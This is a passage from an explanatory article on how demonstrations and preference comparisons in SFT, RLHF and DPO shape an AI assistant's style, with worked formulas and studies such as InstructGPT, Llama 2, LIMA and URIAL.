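# Demonstrations and preference comparisons as sources of an AI assistant's style

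## What are demonstrations and preference comparisons, and what counts as style?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't consistently respond to questions by answering them. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training from human feedback, a base model may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because one quiz question often follows another.

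Later training turns the base model into an assistant, and two kinds of human data have shaped its writing style most. A demonstration is a prompt with a complete answer for the model to imitate. A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Both can affect how long the assistant's answers are, whether they use bullet points, how they open and how often they include hedges.

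### One prompt, two kinds of data

InstructGPT, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT, is an unusually well documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how about 40 contractors supplied both demonstrations and preference comparisons. One prompt defined the word "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using it. A contractor wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity," with no greeting, definition or comment. The prompt and this answer together are the demonstration.

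The base model, GPT-3, responded to the same prompt with a series of wrong definitions, each followed by the instruction to use the word in a sentence. The finished InstructGPT restated the definition and then told a story about Lori, who moved to a city and happened to find a marketing job she loves. Its answer was about 55 words long, compared with 14 for the writer's.

Raters judge answers instead of writing them. In OpenAI's interface, the rater scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked some yes-or-no boxes (did it follow the instruction, does it contain violent content) and then ranked all the answers to the prompt, with ties allowed. If a rater had seen the Margaret sentence beside the Lori answer, the comparison would consist of the prompt, the two answers and an order. Either order is defensible, since the Margaret sentence does exactly what the user asked and the Lori answer explains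 more. The order would not show which property the rater based it on. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that when one answer is shorter, friendlier and more accurate, the model cannot learn which difference led to the preference.

### From demonstrations to a fine-tuned model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on demonstrations by raising the probability of each token in the writer's answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity to minimise is

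$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the writer's next token after the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the loss of pretraining applied to different text. The main change is that developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, as Meta did for the assistant it describes in *Llama 2* (2023), so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

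The loss covers every token of the answer. In the serendipity example, that includes the opening word, the full stop where an exclamation mark might have stood, and normally a special token that ends the answer. The effect of training on the end token is visible in an exercise in the RLHF Book. A small base model at first rambles and repeats its prompt, but after a few hundred training steps on human-written demonstrations, it answers concisely and stops.

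### From comparisons to a trained assistant

A comparison contains no target to copy, so developers have usually put it to work through a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and converts wins and losses between pairs into ratings:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

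Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices likely by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Only the gap between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the writers' demonstrations. Meta's raters also rated the strength of each preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and training aimed for a wider gap when the preference was stronger.

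These scores are noisy. On Meta's own helpfulness test data, the reward model in *Llama 2* matched the raters' choice 63.2% of the time. It matched 80.7% of the time when the rater had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7%, close to chance, when the difference was negligible. Part of this limit comes from disagreement between people, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of cases.

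The next step is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this process can find odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced:

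$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the new model writes. It grows when the reference model would rarely have written those answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this. OpenAI used $\beta = 0.02$ for InstructGPT, and Meta used 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones.

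In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction with either positive sentiment or vivid physical description. Raters chose the best of four continuations, judging only the style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. After training on 5,000 of these judgements, the model was preferred to the one it started from 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. No one had written a demonstration of either style, so comparisons alone can change style, at least in continuations 24 tokens long, which are much simpler than an assistant's answers.

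Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the penalised problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, while $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. The assistant's own probabilities then take the place of the reward model. They imply a score for any answer, which is positive where the assistant has become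 more likely than the reference model to write it:

$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The loss, averaged over the comparisons, has the same form as the reward model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and raises it more when the model still ranks the rejected answer higher.

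Both methods still depend on the demonstrations, because the demonstrations shaped the reference model. Training starts from that model, and the penalty is based on distance from it. Comparison data can also end up serving as demonstrations. In its earlier rounds of preference training, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it, much as if a writer had supplied it.

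### Counting style

Style here means how an answer is written, as distinct from what it asserts. It includes tone, length, layout, opening and closing phrases, hedging and word choice. "Tone" alone is too vague to test, so researchers count specific features of the text.

Length is the simplest measure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counted tokens before and after preference training. It also grouped answers into 20-token bands to see whether the reward rose among answers of similar length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) recorded the share of answers with bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative tone. In nearly 50,000 human votes from LMSYS, a public chatbot arena where users choose between two models' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the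 preferred answers and 15.8% of the others.

Hedges are harder to measure. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) counts words such as "may" and "possibly". *It's How You Ask* (2026) also computes a confidence score, which is the number of confident words divided by one plus the total number of confident and tentative words, multiplied by 100. Word counts are crude, since "may" can also grant permission. Other features can be checked with a yes or no, and the list in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) includes whether an answer begins by approving the user's question and whether it ends with a sentence starting "In short".

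Favoured words are very distinctive. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five 2024-generation assistants had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given only the first token, it was right about 50% of the time. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". When the researchers replaced all the words with a filler and left only the formatting marks, accuracy was still 73.1%.

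In the same test with four smaller open models, formatting marks alone identified the assistant versions 77.7% of the time and the base versions 38.5%, against a chance level of 25%. Sun and colleagues suggest that base models mostly write plain text, which would mean that distinctive layout comes largely from later training. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the assistants answered chat prompts while the base models continued web pages.

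Countable features also tend to occur together. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena. When they tested bold text alone, a one-standard-deviation lead in it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they included headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11%, on a slightly smaller sample, when they added length and measures of language. If preference training increases bold text, it may therefore have increased other features too.

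### What style leaves out

Opinions are separate from style. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) traces how the values a model expresses change during post-training, which concerns what the model asserts. Safety behaviour is also separate, although one answer can display both. In a sample demonstration from *Llama 2*, a user asks for a brutal, sweary roast, and the answer declines, apologises and recommends constructive feedback. Declining is safety behaviour, while the apology and the brief lecture are style. Ability is separate too. A model that can use "serendipity" correctly may or may not add a definition nobody requested, and only the added definition is a matter of style.

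Style overlaps with content. A longer answer may be more complete, and a hedge changes both the tone of a claim and its strength. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on versions of the assistants' answers that another model had paraphrased, and it still reached 91.4% accuracy, so the assistants differ in what they include as well as in how they phrase it. Some of the best-controlled experiments on training data measured opinions or refusals, so their results apply to style only by analogy.

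### The small set and the large one

The two early pipelines used very different amounts of each kind of data.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Llama 2-Chat (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 27,540 |
| Comparison data | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | 1,418,091 pairs |

OpenAI's rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before it dropped ties, since ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. Its demonstrations represent fewer than 12,725 separate pieces of work, because OpenAI built several training items from a single instruction by varying the worked examples in the prompt. Meta's figures cover only the data it commissioned; it also started with public instruction data and used about 1.5 million public comparisons.

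Even so, Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every demonstration. It stopped commissioning demonstrations after checking 180 examples by hand and finding that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the writers'. Comparisons are also often easier to collect, as Rafailov and colleagues note. The imbalance reflects this ease of collection and Meta's judgement that more demonstrations would add little, so it doesn't measure how much each kind of data influences style. These volumes are also out of date, because large sets of model-written demonstrations now work best for most tasks, according to the RLHF Book.

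The question is whether the small set of demonstrations or the large set of preference comparisons determines the assistant's style. Writers and raters both work from written guidelines, and an outsider who could read only the writers' or the raters' guidelines would want whichever better predicts how the finished assistant writes. The choice is not obvious. For InstructGPT, half of the demonstrations for contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens long or shorter, and OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations told raters that a helpful answer does not ramble. Yet Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among the finished model's faults.

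## What can each kind of data teach a model about style?

A writer who answers a prompt makes every choice about style at once. The contractor who wrote the Margaret sentence may never have thought about greetings, but SFT still teaches the model to omit them, along with bold text and closing offers of help. By contrast, a rater who compares two finished answers gives a single label that applies to each answer as a whole.

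### How much information each contains

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes were equally likely. A comparison therefore contains at most one bit, and less if its outcome was predictable. A token can contain many more bits. Models in the LLaMA family have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and finding one blindly takes about 15 yes-or-no questions. In practice a model can predict much of what comes next, so the information in a token is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave it, which is one bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%.

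In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 demonstrations, which came to roughly 750,000 tokens including prompts. At an illustrative two bits per token, that is 1.5 million bits. A comparison is a choice between two answers and holds at most one bit, so 1,000 demonstrations can contain more information than a million comparisons.

But most of that information concerns content, such as how to cook an omelette or what happens in a short story. The stylistic part is small and repetitive. In the 200 answers that Zhou and colleagues wrote, for example, they aimed for a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. A model needs few bits to learn habits like these, whether the bits come from demonstrations or preference comparisons.

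The number of bits also doesn't determine how far training changes a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems by changing only 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. They argue that, over many attempts, the features that affect correctness correlate with the reward and the others average out. A demonstration doesn't show which of its tokens matter, so the model has to learn from all of them.

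Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a training run on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit, the run supplies about 320,000 bits in total. When answers are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousandth as much information per token as supervised training. Both studies used automatic checks of correctness instead of raters, so they bear on style only by analogy.

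The argument partly reverses for style, because greetings, layout and phrasing are irrelevant to getting a sum right but may be exactly what a developer wants a model to learn from a demonstration. A model that learns from every token learns these features too, whether or not anyone intended them.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that the small amount of well-targeted information in sparse rewards is enough only when the desired behaviour is already close to what the model does. On this view, reinforcement learning can quickly improve a skill that the model nearly learned in earlier training, but it could not teach a language from scratch.

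### What a pair of answers can show

A preference label gives information only about features that differ between the two answers. Suppose both answers open with "Certainly!" and the rater picks the first. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the shared opening adds the same amount to both sums. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the sums, so the opening cancels, and training on this pair doesn't directly make "Certainly!" more or less likely. A shared closing phrase generally doesn't cancel exactly, because its probability depends on the text before it, which differs between the answers.

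Reward models have the same limitation, because only the differences between scores matter. If every answer to a prompt contains the same greeting, the greeting adds the same amount to every score, so no number of labels will show how much raters value it.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training can learn when features vary. They show that if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two pools, the Bradley-Terry formula fits the data exactly, with the score

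$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ is the frequency of an answer in the chosen pool and $p_-$ its frequency in the rejected pool. Consider an answer only as "list" or "no list". If 60% of chosen answers and 50% of rejected ones use a list, the list score is $\ln(0.6/0.5)$, the no-list score is $\ln(0.4/0.5)$, and the gap between them is $\ln 1.5$. A greeting that appears in 95% of both pools gets a score of zero. Writers who greeted the user in 95% of their demonstrations would have taught the model to greet.

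This recovery covers only the pairs that the dataset compares, and the reward model has to generalise to anything else. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. Models trained on the two datasets that emphasise safety were 74% and 75% accurate, while one trained on a dataset of the same general kind as the test reached 82%. Pukdee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to poor coverage of the comparisons that mattered in the test. The test measured overall preference, but a dataset that never compares a list with a paragraph would cause a similar problem for style.

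A developer could fill such a gap by editing one answer so that only its layout changes. This isolates the effect of layout, but the two answers are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry formula may then fit poorly. In their simulations, predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons when no set of scores could reproduce the choices, compared with 2.8 points when suitable scores existed.

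The limits on labels don't apply when comparison data is also used as demonstrations. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model to start from, they first fine-tuned on the chosen answers, which trained the model on every token in them.

### Copying and reweighting

The two training objectives also treat frequencies differently. Suppose 60% of the demonstrated answers to some kind of question use a list, and let $q$ be the model's probability of using one. The part of the SFT loss that depends on this choice averages

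$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Ideal imitation therefore reproduces the writers' own mixture, although actual fine-tuning can exaggerate it.

Preference training has a different optimum, the reweighted reference model from which DPO starts. To derive it for one prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation and write the penalised objective as an average over the model's answers:

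$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ brings both terms under one logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

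$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so training can't change it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the total $Z$ drops out and leaves a statement about odds:

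$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The first factor comes from the reference model, and so from pretraining and the demonstrations. The second comes from the comparisons. If two answers have equal scores, the second factor is one and their odds are the same as under the reference model. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) emphasise this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. A habit of style learned from the demonstrations should therefore survive if raters are indifferent to it.

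### From 20% lists to 94%

Now suppose that raters choose the version with a list 60% of the time, the same percentage as in the imitation example. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a reward gap of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, the second factor is

$$e^{(\ln 1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

A reference model that uses lists in 20% of its answers has odds of 0.25 for a list. Multiplying by 58 gives odds of about 14, so the raters' mild preference has produced a model that uses lists in about 94% of its answers.

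If raters choose a form with probability $p$, the multiplier is $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent result and notes that $\beta$ usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training usually raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The next table applies the formula to the same starting point of 20% lists.

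| Raters choose the list | Lists after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 21% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% of the time | 27% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 80% of the time | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column uses OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT. At that setting, a preference for lists so slight that a survey of a few hundred people could easily miss it would more than triple their use.

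How common a form becomes after training depends as much on its odds in the reference model as on the multiplier. Suppose the reference model answers in rhyming couplets at odds of one in a million. If raters chose couplets 60% of the time and $\beta$ were 0.1, the odds would rise to 58 in a million, or about one answer in 17,000, so couplets would still be rare even though raters usually preferred them.

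A stronger preference or a weaker penalty would overcome this in theory. An 80% preference multiplies the odds by about a million, so roughly half of all answers would be in couplets. At $\beta = 0.02$, even the 60% preference would put nearly all answers in couplets. In practice, reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model writes, and the chance of even one in couplets among 100,000 sampled answers is about 10%. Raters who compare the model's own answers would hardly ever see a couplet answer either. DPO doesn't sample, but the score it implies is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is very small, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

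Imitation copies how often writers use a form, while preference training amplifies raters' leanings among forms the model already produces. If writers disagree about lists, ideal SFT produces an assistant that uses them as often as the writers did, whereas preference training can produce a fixed habit even when raters disagree. Demonstrations can also introduce a form that the base model almost never used, because they supply the tokens. The GPT-2 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues fits this account of preference training, since comparisons alone made fiction more cheerful and GPT-2 could already write cheerful sentences.

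### Where the amplification comes from

The labels themselves contain no exaggeration. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that when raters choose as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to an implicit distribution over answers that explains their choices. In the list example, that distribution is 60% lists and 40% prose, and a developer could in principle train the model to match it.

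Standard training doesn't make a model match the raters' frequencies, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It would do so only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gave every answer the same probability, which no language model does. When the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with an objective that matches the raters over all possible texts, it began to write nonsense. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each token, rose to more than 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard training. Most strings of tokens are gibberish that no rater ever saw, so the reference model is needed to keep them out. A modified objective, which excluded texts that the reference model gave very low probability, restored fluent output and moved the model closer to the reward model's preferences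 than standard training did.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty merely counteracts. The formula supports the second account in one respect, because without the penalty the ideal model would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if just 51% of raters preferred it. The penalty therefore preserves some variety, but only a little at its usual strength.

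The objection from Slocum and colleagues is still reasonable, because a single number, $\beta$, controls both how closely the model follows the reference and how varied its answers are. Their method splits $\beta$ into two numbers. When they asked for short stories about a doctor, both of the samples they print from a DPO-trained model open with "Dr. Amelia", while the samples from their method have characters named Alanna and Emma Hughes.

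### Where real training departs from the example

The list example assumes a single yes-or-no feature, a reward gap that is the same for every prompt and answer, and training that reaches the optimum. Each assumption can fail, and the failures don't all change the outcome in the same direction.

Preferences may depend on the prompt. Suppose all raters want lists for 60% of prompts, such as requests for instructions, and prose for the rest. Raters again choose lists 60% of the time overall, but an ideal model would use lists for the first group of prompts and prose for the second, so about 60% of its answers would contain lists. The 94% figure applies when raters disagree about the same prompt, or when the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

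The gap may also vary between answers, and the effect of this is less intuitive. Suppose every prose answer scores 0, half of the list answers score 0.5 and the other half score −0.5. Raters would then choose lists exactly half the time. But the weighting is exponential in the score, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of a good list against prose rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, while those of a bad list fall by the same factor. Overall, the odds of a list rise about 74-fold. A form can therefore spread because its best examples are very good, even if raters have no general preference for it. Equal variation among the prose answers would cancel the effect.

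Because features of style tend to occur together, the reward model can also learn to favor lists when raters liked something else about the answers that contained them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces such errors to incidental differences between chosen and rejected answers in the training data.

The reference model and the raters may not influence style independently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers that are more probable under base models, even among equally correct answers. Conventional phrasing would then start with a higher probability and also win more comparisons.

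Finally, training may stop somewhere other than the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train models to convergence and don't always include the penalty. Stopping early limits the amplification but, as Xiao and colleagues point out, doesn't change the target. Two simulations show that the outcome also depends heavily on the model. In one by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, two separate groups of actions earned equal rewards, and reinforcement learning kept using both whenever $\beta$ was above zero, as the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead simulated models that choose each token from the previous one alone and so could not represent the ideal solution. From all eight random starting points, training produced almost only valid outputs but lost nearly all variety, even though other models of the same type would have come closer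 to the ideal.

Large language models are far more flexible than those toy models, but they too can only approximate $\pi^*$, so the formula predicts the direction of a change in style better than its size. Even collapse onto one form is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human texts they should resemble.

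## How few demonstrations are enough to set tone and format?

Learning a style takes little information, so a small set of demonstrations should be enough to teach it. The best-known evidence is LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues built by training Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference comparisons. They argued that its success supports the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

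This combines the claim that a model can learn a style from very few examples with the claim that later training teaches it almost nothing else. Most of the evidence since 2023 supports the first claim, but the second is still in dispute.

### LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations

| Source | Demonstrations | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
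| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, short fiction and poems | 150 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of LIMA's training answers in a uniform tone, but these were fairly short and made up only about a tenth of the answer text. More than half came from wikiHow articles. LIMA therefore mostly imitated people writing for a website, and the researchers controlled its style by choosing and editing what those people had written.

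They took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers. They removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks. They changed the usual opening of wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer". They took no answers from Reddit's general question forum, since popular replies on Reddit are often jokes.

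The minimum length for Stack Exchange answers, roughly 200 words, had a large effect by itself. It would have excluded a one-sentence answer like the one about Margaret.

### What the raters compared

Crowd workers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had preference training. LIMA also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which has the same base model and was trained on 52,000 demonstrations generated by DaVinci003. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers individually, they rated half as excellent and six as failures.

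So 1,000 demonstrations can produce a good assistant, but comparing LIMA with other models gives weaker evidence about where its style comes from. All of those models except Alpaca differed from LIMA in their base model as well as their later training, so LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 may come partly from its base model, LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues also didn't give a copy of LIMA preference training, which would have shown what that training adds. Raters chose the more helpful answer, which they might have preferred for its tone, length or content, and nobody counted lists, hedges or opening phrases.

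Zhou and colleagues then varied the demonstrations for a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and ChatGPT graded the resulting answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than the one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than the one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers did not improve the score.

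The grades partly measured style. ChatGPT's grading instructions reserved a 6 for answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The filters had selected for length and an impersonal voice as well as quality. The half-point gap could come from better content, a more assistant-like style or both.

### Thirty dialogues and six layouts

LIMA's training set contained only single questions and answers, and in ten test conversations, 15 of the model's 42 replies failed. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model. In ten new conversations, only one of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They concluded that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and that the dialogues merely brought out this ability. The test was small and measured the quality of the replies, not their tone or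 format specifically, but the improvement is large for 30 examples.

Early versions of LIMA often ignored requests for a particular structure, so the researchers also added six demonstrations with set layouts, such as a product page with the sections "Highlights", "About the Product" and "How to Use". They then asked for a marketing plan for a coffee shop with five named sections. Without the six demonstrations, the model had written an executive summary for an invented coffee bar instead of following the requested sections. With them, it used the requested headings and put bullet points under them, although the training data contained no marketing plans. Zhou and colleagues published only two such cases, so the size of the effect is unknown.

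LIMA could also handle some formats with no close match in its training data. On 20 such prompts, including a request for a stand-up routine, it failed 20% of the time and gave excellent answers 45% of the time, about the same as on ordinary prompts.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared an assistant with its base model token by token to find the effect of later training. The assistant answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the base model then ranks the candidates for the next token, given the prompt and the assistant's answer so far. A position is "unshifted" if the assistant's token is the base model's first choice, and "shifted" if the base model ranks it below third.

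Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models. Across 1,000 prompts, an average of 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, and only 5% to 7% were shifted in each pair. In one answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and most of the details of the dog's weight and length were unshifted. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "sorry", the "Here" of "Here are some" and the beginning of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder.

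Shifts were also concentrated at the start of answers. Soon after the fifth token, the assistant's token was, on average, among the five that the base model rated most likely.

These percentages make the change look smaller than it is, because the base model is given the assistant's preceding words before it ranks each token. Once an answer has opened with "Thank you for asking!" and numbered its first point, a base model will probably continue in the same manner. On its own, it would soon diverge. If it had an independent 77.7% chance of matching each token, it would reproduce a 20-token opening less than 1% of the time. A few shifted tokens near the start can therefore set the style of a whole answer.

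The study doesn't separate the effects of demonstrations and comparisons. One of its assistants, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had both SFT and preference training, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only SFT. All three shifted a similar share of tokens, and often the same words. SFT alone can evidently produce such shifts, but preference training might still have changed Llama 2's style in ways that this comparison missed. Testing that would require comparing Llama-2-7B-Chat with its own SFT version instead of with the base model. Vicuna also doesn't clearly show the effect of SFT alone, because it learned from conversations with ChatGPT, and preference training may have done much to shape ChatGPT's style.

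Later studies of mathematical reasoning compare SFT with reinforcement learning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that SFT left 78.9% of tokens unshifted and shifted 5.5%, close to the figures from 2023. SFT caused broader shifts than reinforcement learning, and many of them involved formatting. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly, while SFT more often promoted tokens from outside its top three. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT shifted many kinds of words, including some unrelated to the task.

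This pattern fits the earlier contrast between copying and reweighting. But none of these three studies trained on raters' style preferences, so they support the same conclusion about preference training only by analogy.

### Style from three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues next tried to produce an assistant's style without training. Their method, URIAL, places general instructions and three worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in total, before the user's question. The example answers restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list where suitable and end with a short summary. Lin and colleagues modelled this structure on ChatGPT and similar assistants.

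With plainly written examples, the base model Llama-2-7B gave answers that averaged 87 words, and GPT-4 graded them 3.23 out of 5 for how engaging they were. With URIAL, its answers averaged 200 words and scored 4.65. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same base model after both kinds of training, averaged 247 words and scored 4.70. URIAL did better still with stronger base models. Mistral 7B with URIAL scored 4.63 across six qualities, compared with 4.44 for the developer's fine-tuned version.

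URIAL's examples aren't the only source of the assistant's style, because its general instructions, which Lin and colleagues adapted from Llama-2-Chat, also describe a polite and helpful assistant. But the prompt changed none of the model's parameters, so the base model must already have been able to write in this style. Unlike the rhyming couplets in the earlier example, which were too rare to come up during preference training, the assistant's style becomes likely as soon as the context suggests it.

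### Tone comes before layout

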